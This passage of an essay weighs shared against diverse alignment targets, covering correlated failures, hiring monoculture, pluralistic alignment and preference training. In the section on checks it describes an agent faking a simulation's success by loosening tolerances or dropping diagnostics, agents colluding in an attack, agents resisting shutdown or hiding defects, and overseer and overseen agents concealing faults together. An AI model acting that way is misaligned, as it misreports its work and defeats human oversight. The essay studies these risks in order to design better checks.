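| Number of agents | All harmful, if independent | All harmful, with a 2% shared cause |
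|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0004% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0000% |

With five agents, the risk is about 2,000 times what it would be if the agents failed independently, and adding more agents can never bring it below 2%. Going from five agents to a thousand barely reduces the risk, while halving the chance of the shared cause halves it.

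A shared cause this small would be hard to notice. It gives any two agents a correlation of only about 0.18, less than half the 0.4 that Begin and colleagues measured between errors of different model families. Their figure is for wrong answers, so it may not apply to harmful behaviour. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that shared biases in training data may explain why the proprietary models' ethical profiles looked alike, and such biases could be a shared cause.

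The calculation also favors the proposal, because it counts only the cases in which *every* agent turns harmful. This makes sense if one sound agent can stop all the others. If stopping them takes a majority, three harmful agents out of five are enough for disaster, and the chance of that is 0.86% even if the agents are fully independent. Where one failure is enough to do the damage, as with the poison instructions, adding agents increases the risk.

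Managed misalignment might also raise the 10%, because agents with deliberately different goals may be more likely to turn harmful than agents whose developers tried to align them as closely as possible. If careful alignment brought a single system's risk down to 1%, that system would be safer than five divergent agents with a 2% chance of all turning harmful from a shared cause. If that chance were only 0.5%, the five agents would be safer, provided that any one of them could stop the rest.

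### What a check needs in order to work

A checker needs different blind spots from the system it checks, or it will miss the same faults. Giving two copies of a model different roles may make them argue for different conclusions, but it doesn't supply facts the model never learned. For example, if the model hasn't learned that a bridge has a weight limit, a copy told to find the fastest route for a lorry won't object to crossing it, and neither will a copy told to find the cheapest.

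A checking system needs the power to stop the system it checks. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation and can make it finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that reveals the problem. If a second agent only comments afterwards, the false result stays in place. DeBardeleben proposes "engineered heterogeneity", under which the process that proposes an action is never the only one to approve and audit it. Approval should be stricter when the action could do more harm or would be harder for people to undo.

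Approval often has to be fast as well. DeBardeleben notes that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions taken over several days in the July attack. No committee of people could have reviewed them one by one, so much of the checking would have to be automatic. But a checker that can halt other systems can also misuse that power, so it needs to be checked too.

Divergent systems can check one another only if they don't collude. In July, agents that might have restrained one another joined forces instead. The commentator Fareed Zakaria, quoted in Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, attributes this partly to OpenAI having trained its models to be persistent and collaborative, qualities developers usually want. Different goals give agents less reason to work together, but two agents with unrelated goals may both benefit from more computing power, and each could approve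 the other's requests. In the debates, the open models expressed more diverse opinions than the proprietary ones, but their provocateurs also produced a denser network of agreement.

People who check one another in government or business usually have something to lose if others catch them helping with a fraud. According to DeBardeleben, AI systems lack such a stake, since they have no career to protect and prison can't deter them. Developers could try to give them a stake, but an agent that cares about its own future might resist being shut down or hide its defects.

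Finally, the agents need a shared standard for settling disputes. In the example of the city's water supply, the economic agent sees the wildlife agent as an obstacle, while the wildlife agent sees the dam as a disaster. Without a shared standard, the more persuasive or powerful agent wins, even if the other is closer to human interests. The preprint recommends teaming up with whichever agents are most aligned with human interests, which requires people to judge which agents those are. If people can judge this well enough to choose allies, they can also use that judgement to improve the agents.

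The standard could come from people, who would decide the disputes, or from a fixed rule, rather than from a central AI. For example, any objection could put an action on hold until a person has looked at it. Such a rule suits cases where waiting is safe, but it can delay many good actions. If each of five checkers independently objects to 5% of good actions by mistake, about 23% of good actions end up on hold. The agents must also accept decisions that go against them, so even managed misalignment needs a small common target.

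### Different goals, or different designs with the same goal

Systems can meet three of these conditions without having different goals. DeBardeleben's proposal has one system propose an action and another approve it, but both can aim for an accurate simulation. They can differ in their training data, their tools, or what they can observe. Similarly, a company worried about mistakes in its accounts hires a second accountant who uses a different method but also wants the accounts to be right.

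Using different designs doesn't help if the systems share a flawed goal, as when raters everywhere reward confident tax advice without checking the calculations. A system trained only for accuracy would have an incentive to flag the errors. This is the strongest argument for giving systems different goals, because a flaw in a shared goal is the one flaw that every system faithful to that goal will have.

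Systems with the same design can still make different errors if they have different goals, as they did in the simulated betting market of Begin and colleagues. But the errors differed there because the market included malicious copies that deliberately bet against the truth.

A compromise is to give systems different tasks under the same final goal. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue for opposite verdicts, but both follow the rules of the court and accept its judgement. Similarly, a developer could train one model to write a medical summary and reward another for every error it finds, with both serving the patient. This keeps much of the benefit of disagreement without requiring anyone to build a system with goals that are bad for people. Whether it makes the combined system more robust depends on how much the two models' errors differ, which only tests of mixed systems can establish.

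## The case for a shared target

Employers already face a version of this choice. If many of them screen applicants with the same software, which critics call algorithmic monoculture, its mistakes fall on the same people everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture, comparing it with polyculture, where each firm uses its own algorithm. They answer three objections: that monoculture shuts some people out, distorts people's efforts to improve their prospects, and wastes information. Their argument is about hiring, so it supports a shared target for AI systems only to the extent that the two cases are alike.

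### A fixed number of jobs

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a severe bottleneck. It cites an argument by Creel and Hellman that even a highly accurate algorithm is unfair if the people it wrongly rejects have nowhere else to go.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms can't all hire the same person. Once the first firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. If the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without a job no matter how many algorithms the firms use.

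They give an example with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person, with Firm 1 choosing first. A single shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and C misses out in the two where C comes last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings:

| Firm 1 hires | Rankings by Firm 1 that lead to this | Rankings by Firm 2 that leave C without a job | Pairs in which C misses out |
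|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 (B above C) | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 (A above C) | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, so if all rankings are equally likely, the risk is one in three under either arrangement.

The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs at 90 firms, each with its own algorithm. A minority can be shut out even if no algorithm ranks its members at the bottom, because a candidate who comes second in all 90 rankings still gets nothing if every firm has a different favourite. Monoculture is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, because whichever one the firms share will shut a group out. If no algorithm is that biased, only polyculture could shut out a whole group, and it would do so by accident.

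Critics could also object that a single algorithm gives some people no chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates differ in merit, so equal chances aren't necessarily fair. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the first is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. Polyculture also doesn't guarantee that people take turns getting jobs. If one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, then B goes without a job, and does so again the next year if both firms reverse their rankings.

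The reply is weaker for screening, where the number of places isn't fixed. Suppose each firm in the example interviews its algorithm's top two candidates. With one algorithm, C gets no interview in 2 of 6 cases. With two, C gets none only if both rank C last, which happens in 4 of 36 cases, so polyculture cuts the risk from one in three to one in nine.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied screening of this kind using 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Pymetrics scores applicants on how they play online games and recommends those above a threshold. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than chance would predict. In simulations of wider applications, applicants needed to apply for 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%,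 compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing a screen is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. The pymetrics data can't be used to test this because they record recommendations, not hires. But they show that shared software can concentrate rejections on the same people when nothing limits how many it rejects.

### Effort and gaming

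Monoculture might leave people too little control over their prospects, because an applicant who learns from a rejection gains nothing if every other firm reuses the old score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications. They add that under polyculture, people benefit from sending more applications, which is easier for those with money and time.

The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game. A trick may raise an applicant's score a lot on one algorithm and not at all on the others, while real improvement raises every score a little. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a simple monoculture may encourage gaming, but note that under polyculture an applicant could still pick one firm and game its algorithm. They conclude that considerations of agency don't clearly favour either arrangement.

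Gaming is more dangerous in AI safety than in hiring. An applicant who fools every firm still takes only one job, but an attacker who finds a way past a model's safeguards can use it against every copy of that model.

### Pooling information and exploring

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection from information more seriously. They discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which each firm's algorithm measures a candidate's true quality plus random error. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%, provided that very large errors are rare enough. If very large errors are common, hiring becomes no better than a lottery. Hedden and Raghavan also discuss the model behind the proof about shared hiring algorithms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021).

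Both models assume that different algorithms make independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan find this implausible, because algorithms train on overlapping data and human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive people. They also expect firms to seek their own information when it benefits them. They cite a result that if firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total benefit is at least half of the best achievable. This still allows a loss of up to half, though they expect the loss usually to be much smaller.

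Varied algorithms can also explore more. For example, diners in a town with two restaurants might all pick the one with the better average rating so far. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early, people may stop going, and its rating then can't recover. With one shared record, a single run of bad luck steers everyone to the worse restaurant. If five groups keep separate records and each has a 20% chance of settling on the worse restaurant, the chance that all five do so is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

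Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this. Over a long enough period, someone who sees all the records is more likely to identify the better option under polyculture, though the groups that settled on the worse restaurant keep eating there unless someone tells them. Something similar could happen in preference training. If every developer dropped a style of answer after a few poor ratings, nobody would collect the ratings that might show it was better than it first seemed.

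They suggest several reasons this may matter less in practice. Platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately try out options that look second-best, and some users ignore recommendations. Firms also have to explore when hiring, because only one of them can hire the top candidate.

### One algorithm built from many

The strongest reply to the objection from information is that a monoculture can have the advantages of a polyculture. A developer could combine the varied algorithms into an ensemble for every firm to use. At worst, the ensemble could reproduce the decisions the separate algorithms would have made. It could also make better ones, because each decision would draw on the information in all the algorithms.

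Hedden and Raghavan tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1. Each firm's estimate of a candidate contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ensemble averaged the firms' estimates. Firms hired the best candidates with the ensemble, slightly weaker ones with separate algorithms, and the weakest with an ordinary shared algorithm. In a second simulation, firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned from the results. They lost far less through poor hiring with the ensemble than with the other arrangements, and they identified the best candidates about as well as they did with separate algorithms.

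The simulations gave the firms independent errors, which is the best case for an ensemble. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the typical error from 0.5 to 0.16. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging only cuts it to 0.34. At a correlation of 0.7, the typical error is 0.43, hardly better than that of a single estimate.

Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that such an ensemble is practical. Its developer would have to collect and clean the data used by every algorithm, even when an extra source, such as one firm's personality test, added little. To include human judgement, the developer would have to ask every hiring manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automating the decision.

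Ensembles are also harder to use with AI assistants, because running ten large models on every question costs roughly ten times as much as running one, and ten pieces of advice are harder to average than ten scores. An ensemble also needs varied members, and if every firm buys the ensemble and stops developing its own algorithm, nobody supplies new members that use different information. And if developers train all the members towards the same preferences, averaging won't remove an error that those preferences cause. The ensemble reply therefore supports using a single combined system, but it gives no reason to train its parts towards a common target.

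### When losses have no limit

If 1,000 candidates compete for 900 jobs, 100 will not get one, however badly the hiring algorithm ranks them. Each person it wrongly rejects leaves a job for somebody else. But when an assistant gives a patient the wrong advice about a medicine, nobody else gets a correct answer as a result.

If 1,000 patients ask one assistant about the same medicine, a single mistake can reach all of them. As with the ten hospitals, using independent systems would make it far less likely that every patient is affected, without changing the average number of failures. The reply about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply here, because the number of patients who can be harmed isn't fixed.

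Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their reply depends on the setting. Every film award can go to the same actor, so monoculture probably would shut more actors out. They expect competition to limit this, since few people would watch a second ceremony that always copied the first. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. In medicine, competition is less likely to correct a mistake that two assistants share, because a patient can't easily tell that they share it.

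A shared AI target could do well on nearly every day and still be the worse choice because of a few disastrous ones. In *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013) found a similar effect in financial networks, where diversification became harmful once only about 2% of shocks came from a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are much more likely than under a bell curve.

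### Finding and repairing faults

Uniformity can make faults easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that investigators can trace discrimination to a single ranking under monoculture, whereas under polyculture the outcome depends on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire.

Computer security has had a similar debate. In 2003, Bruce Schneier and other experts warned that one attack could reach every computer running the same software, but Marcus Ranum rejected the warning (Schneier, 2010, *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*). In *Software Monoculture*, Schneier also finds flaws in the case against uniformity. Even computers with the same software differ a little, and fast patches limit the spread of an attack. Running two systems takes more money and expertise, and he considers one operating system secured by experts far safer than two set up by less skilled staff. *Software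 Monocultures*, an opinion piece in the trade magazine Architecture & Governance, adds that malicious behaviour is easier to spot when all the machines are alike, though its evidence is mostly the writer's own experience.

A shared fault also produces more reports in one place. If a fault shows up in one conversation in 100,000, a developer whose assistant has 10 million conversations a day sees it 100 times a day. If twenty developers share those conversations equally and each assistant has a different but equally common fault, each developer sees its fault five times a day. The total number of bad answers is the same, but each developer has far less evidence to work from.

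The single developer also has only one repair to make, though it can't update copies that people have downloaded, and rival companies with similar preference targets still have to retrain their own models. A bad repair would spread just as widely as a good one. When two systems disagree, at least one must be wrong, but uniformity removes this way of noticing a fault and may make a shared mistake look like a consensus.

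### Agents with the same goal

A shared goal also gives AI agents fewer reasons for conflict. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals that leaves at least one worse off than necessary and benefits nobody. An assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which would be bad for everyone else.

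GovSim is a set of simulations in which language models share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In another experiment, five models each played the leaders of eight countries, and all five showed some escalation even from neutral starting conditions. These models are now old, but the incentives behind such conflicts remain. Managed misalignment, which deliberately gives agents different goals, would add to those incentives.

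However, a common training target doesn't necessarily give agents the same goal. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between agents that want the same outcome and agents whose goals only mirror each other, like two runners who each want to win. Preference training mostly produces the second kind, since each assistant learns to help its own user. If a buyer and a seller use copies of one assistant to haggle over a flat, the buyer's copy pushes the price down and the seller's pushes it up. So aligning every agent to its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for, doesn't prevent conflict between principals whose interests differ.

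Agents with the same goal can still get in each other's way if their habits are incompatible. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to give way to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to do so by moving left, which they describe as the Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

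Cooperation between AI agents isn't always desirable. Some safety methods have one AI system oversee another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods tend to rely on the two systems having different objectives. An agent that recognises its opponent as a near-copy of itself may reason that the other will make the same choice, and so cooperate without communicating. Such cooperation could settle a dispute peacefully, but it could also help an overseer and the agent it oversees hide a fault from people.

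### A common goal with varied designs

AI systems could share a goal but differ in their data, training methods and design, like the two accountants who use different methods on the same accounts. In this middle view, the shared goal is meant to keep the systems from working against one another, and their differences would provide the variety that a good ensemble needs.

Software engineers have long used different programs to do the same job. According to *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013), they first proposed this to tolerate faults, and later studies found security benefits too. One of the best combinations included OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003, four operating systems that do much the same job.

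Diversity helps only if the alternatives are good enough. In simulations of attacks on computer networks, *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that diversity doesn't always improve security, because its effect depends largely on how secure each version is. When diversity did help, varying several layers of the software helped more than varying one.

A small calculation shows how demanding this condition can be. Suppose two hospitals can both use a system that fails on 1% of days, or one of them can switch to a different system. Let the harm again be the square of the number of systems that fail on a given day. Two identical copies, which always fail together, give an expected harm of 0.040. The mixed pair gives:

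| Failure rate of the different system | Expected harm, unrelated errors | Expected harm, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 2% | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 3% | 0.041 | 0.054 |

At ρ = 0.4, switching stops being worthwhile once the different system fails about 1.9 times as often as the original. If the errors are unrelated, it can fail almost three times as often before the benefit disappears.

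Supporters of the middle view therefore have to show that different designs reduce the correlation between errors enough to make up for any loss of quality. They also have to show that the systems can work together; the driving agents failed because they had the same goal but different training. Even then, varying the designs won't correct a mistake in the goal or settle what the goal should be when users want different things.

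## The case for many targets instead of one

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would find that intrusive. If 60% of raters prefer a secular reply, a reward model that has no information about the user will score it higher, and training will favour it for everybody, including the 40% who preferred the religious one. Supporters of pluralistic alignment accept aligning AI systems to users' preferences but think averaging those preferences is a mistake.

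Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that RLHF fits a model to the average preference and so treats differences between people as noise, not as information about what people want. Their case rests mostly on fairness and usefulness rather than resilience. They argue that a model tuned so firmly to one outlook that it can't adopt another is of little use to people with other outlooks. They mention algorithmic monoculture only briefly, as a source of unfairness.

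### One question under each kind of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Take the question of whether an elderly mother who needs daily care should move in with her children. Suppose 50% of people in her country would say yes, 30% would pay for carers in her own home, and 20% would choose a care home.

| Target | What the assistant recommends |
|---|---|
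| Single average | Moving in, to nearly everyone who asks |
| Overton pluralism | All three arrangements, with the reasons for each |
| Steerable pluralism | Moving in, to a user who wants advice based on family duty; carers at home, to one who puts independence first |
| Distributional pluralism | Moving in half the time, carers at home 30% of the time, a care home 20% of the time |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Somebody has to decide which answers fall inside the window, and if they make it too wide, the assistant will present weak views as equal to strong ones. With steerable pluralism, somebody has to decide which outlooks users may choose, and broad labels such as nationality encourage stereotypes.

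Distributional pluralism requires a target population, and the model will repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them. It suits simulated opinion surveys better than advice, because someone who asks once gets a single answer picked at random. It limits the harm from a mistaken majority because some users get different advice, but those users lose out when the majority is right. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried to train models this way. One of them combined the outputs of separate models for different communities, weighted by each community's share of the population. This assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

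Developers could also replace the average and still keep a single target. Sorensen and colleagues suggest estimating how much each member of a "jury" of n people would like an answer, then combining these scores, uᵢ, with a formula such as

w = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average. As α grows, the least satisfied people count for more, until only the least satisfied person matters. (At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean takes its place.) Suppose three people score one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.7, but at α = 2 the second scores higher, 5.6 against 2.5. Choosing the second answer may be fairer to the third person, but the formula doesn't make systems more diverse if every developer picks the same α.

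### Why ordinary sampling hides minority preferences

All of these schemes require developers to find out what different people prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, first released in 2025, that the usual way of collecting preferences hides much of the variety.

The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four answers to each. One answer was the default from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers had picked the other three by hand, two to represent opposite values and one to balance them. They focused their analysis on two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and "survival" values (economic and physical security)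 versus self-expression.

People in every country varied widely on both contrasts. The researchers then had 21 leading open and commercial models answer the same prompts freely, and a judge based on GPT-4o classified the values in the answers. In English, all 21 models gave almost entirely secular, self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of the human preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

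Some of the spread among people is probably chance, because each person's position is estimated from at most 20 choices. But chance can't explain why every model leaned the same way. The comparison also can't show that preference training caused the lean, because it did not include versions of the models without that training.

The lean matters for data collection because developers usually ask raters to choose among answers sampled independently from a model. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, only about 15% of sets of four will contain one (1 − 0.96⁴). In the other 85%, a rater with traditional values has to pick the least unsuitable secular answer, and the developer records a preference for it. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one with survival values. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably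 widen the range of values.

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. In practice, they instruct one model to write four answers together that should "represent diverse values". This raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

They also tested whether the remedy helps models learn, using prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, to steer two Llama models towards each of the four values. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated answers from a single model won about 70–90% of the time. An AI judge replaced the human raters and also graded the results, so the experiment shows that models could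 learn the values but doesn't show whether users would be happier.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, while PRISM contains 27,172. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so developers can see where they disagree.

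### Training on ratings that disagree

Developers have to decide what to do with conflicting ratings. For their AAAI-26 paper, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants rated answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They disagreed on about 85% of the answers.

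The researchers used DPO to tune seven small models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. The choice of group had a small effect on the models. Those tuned on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those tuned on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Models tuned on liberal raters scored about 0.05 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservative raters, and the gap between models tuned on white and Black raters was similar, with the former scoring higher. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal, so a model tuned to a group still averages over people with different preferences. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

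How the researchers handled disagreement made more difference:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information about safety that majority voting discards. However, the plain average did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings, which counts against the view that averaging is the problem. If two raters give an answer 3 out of 5 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority vote is 3, but the average is 3.7, which rounds to 4 and so partly reflects the third rater's higher score. The weak result for unanimous ratings may be partly because that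 rule discards most of the data.

### Agents for everyone, and agents for each person

At its furthest, steerable pluralism could give each user a separate target. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects people's choices, first with old Facebook data from 1,000 US users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed, either as a generic agent that knew nothing about the user or as a personalised agent that had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their status updates. The researchers compared both agents' choices with random picks from the same pairs.

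In a second study, 348 participants chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. Agents running on GPT-5-mini chose from the same lists, and the personalised ones had a summary of the participant's ChatGPT history. The table gives the agents' difference from the human baseline in each study, in standardised units:

| | Generic, Facebook | Personalised, Facebook | Generic, second study | Personalised, second study |
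|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (choosing less popular things) | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Range of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Psychological range | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

A person's "psychological range" is high if their choices appeal to many personality types. Generic agents pushed everyone towards popular things. Personalisation reduced this convergence, and in the second study it made the agents' selections more distinctive than people's own choices. But it narrowed each person's range in three of the four comparisons, and the range of topics in the second study stayed about the same. Matz and colleagues attribute the narrowing to agents repeatedly picking what is most typical of the user.

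A population of personalised agents can therefore look diverse while each person meets less variety. This may make mistakes harder to catch. For example, someone whose agent picks all their news from the kind of outlet they already read is less likely to see a correction elsewhere. The study didn't test this, though, because it measured tastes in films, which can't be right or wrong.

### Whether different values bring different failures

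A single model can satisfy any of Sorensen and colleagues' definitions of pluralistic alignment, so a developer could adopt it without adding a second system. Even if two companies tune the same base model to opposed values, both assistants may keep the base model's mistakes.

No published study appears to have measured whether tuning models to opposed values makes them fail on different occasions. In a simple experiment, researchers could tune several copies of one base model to opposed values and, as a control, several more to the same values. They would then compare the error correlation ρ within each group on factual questions and on attacks. They would need the control to separate the effect of values from the ordinary randomness of training.

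Some security weaknesses can remain when developers change a model's values. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces a model on Hugging Face from which developers had tuned 24 others, and which 82 hosted applications used. The model's original file has a flaw that might let an attacker run code on a server that loads it. Tuning such a model towards different values does not fix a flaw in the file.

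For factual errors, the closest evidence comes from experiments that give copies of one model different roles. In *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), panels of five simulated medical specialists diagnosed patients. Giving the agents different specialties lowered their error correlation only from 0.690 to 0.648 with a Qwen model, and from 0.667 to 0.644 with a Gemma model. For the Qwen panel, this raises N_eff from 1.33 to 1.39, equivalent to adding a small fraction of one independent doctor.

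Assigning roles sometimes makes models' errors differ more. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert judged whether evidence supported a claim. The advocate and the expert made much the same errors on every dataset, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.93. The correlation between the sceptic and the advocate varied more across datasets, from 0.29 to 0.98. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas on judging which stories are alike. Members of the more distinct set were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46) but individually less accurate, and the two sets did about equally well by majority vote. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which tested 23 small models, teams with the most varied personas were less accurate than teams that debated without personas.

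A lower correlation between two assistants' mistakes can be worthless if one assistant simply makes more of them. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that language models scored 33% lower on reasoning tests, on average, when told to answer as a physically disabled person than when told to answer as an able-bodied one. The role added mistakes based on prejudice. Suppose one assistant gets 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and another gets the same 20 wrong plus 20 more. The correlation between their mistakes is 0.61, compared with 1 for identical copies, but the second assistant catches none of the first one's mistakes.

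Giving agents different roles is not the same as giving them different values, and a prompt changes a model less deeply than training can. Prompting may not even produce much variety in values. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told five agents to answer a values survey as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical answers of the real populations were 44 points apart on average. When a single model ran all five agents, the best of the 18 models tested produced an average gap of 36 points. Mixing models raised that maximum by less than two points, and letting the agents see one another's answers made their answers more similar.

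Using many targets should make some errors more varied, because different raters catch different mistakes. For example, a developer who hired accountants as raters would train away mistakes in tax advice that other developers' raters overlook. But this affects only mistakes that come from the ratings, not those that come from the base model.

Suppose two assistants built on the same base model each get 10 questions in 100 wrong. If eight of each assistant's errors come from the base model and two from its own, unrelated group of raters, the assistants share about eight errors, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.78. If two come from the base model and eight from the raters, they share between two and three, and ρ falls to 0.18. Compared with a common target, separate targets would make the assistants far better at catching each other's mistakes in the second case, but barely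 better in the first.

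## Whether preference training makes systems alike

Mathematically, training different models on the same ratings pulls them towards the same answers, which is a reason to expect them to share mistakes. There is also experimental evidence that preference training makes the errors of copies of one model more correlated. There is much less evidence about models from different developers, and other causes could explain most of it.

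### How a shared reward pulls two models together

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) sets out the usual goal of preference training, a high reward with a penalty for drift, as a formula. For prompts x and answers y, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's choices have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that distance counts against the reward. The goal has an exact solution, on which DPO relies:

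π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The formula multiplies the probability the starting model gave each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two companies' models choose between answers A and B. The first picks A half the time and the second picks it 20% of the time. Both companies then train their models on a reward that favours A by 1 point, with β = 0.25. This multiplies each model's odds of choosing A over B by e⁴, or about 55, so the first model's odds go from 1:1 to about 55:1 and the second's from 1:4 to about 14:1.

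| | First model picks A | Second model picks A | Both pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| After, with a shared reward | 98% | 93% | 91.5% |
| After, if the second company's reward favours B by 1 | 98% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

If A is wrong, the shared reward has raised the chance that both models err from 10% to 91.5%.

The size of the effect depends on β and on the starting model. At β = 1, the odds grow only 2.7 times, and both models pick A about 30% of the time. A model that initially gave A a chance of 1 in 1,000 would pick it only about 5% of the time after training with β = 0.25. Preference training multiplies the odds a model already gives an answer, so the result still depends on what the model learned earlier.

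Raters often prefer the right answer. Suppose both models guess at random between two answers on 100 questions, and raters favour the right answer on 80 of them and the wrong one on 20. Before training, each model is wrong on about 50 questions and both are wrong on about 25, so their errors are unrelated. After training with the same reward gap and β = 0.25, each is wrong on about 21 questions and both are wrong on about 19, which gives an error correlation of 0.89. The correlation rises even though the number of shared errors falls, because training removes most of the errors that weren't shared. Someone who uses one assistant is much better off, but paying for a second to check the first adds almost nothing, because the second is also wrong on about 19 of the 21 questions the first gets wrong.

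In practice, training does not reach the exact solution, and rival companies' rewards are at most similar, so the effect is probably smaller than in these examples.

### Raters prefer what is familiar

Raters at different companies may favour the same answers because people tend to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it to well-known findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to read.

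They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. As a measure of how typical a text is, they used the probability that a base model gave it. Their formula for the reward is

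r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

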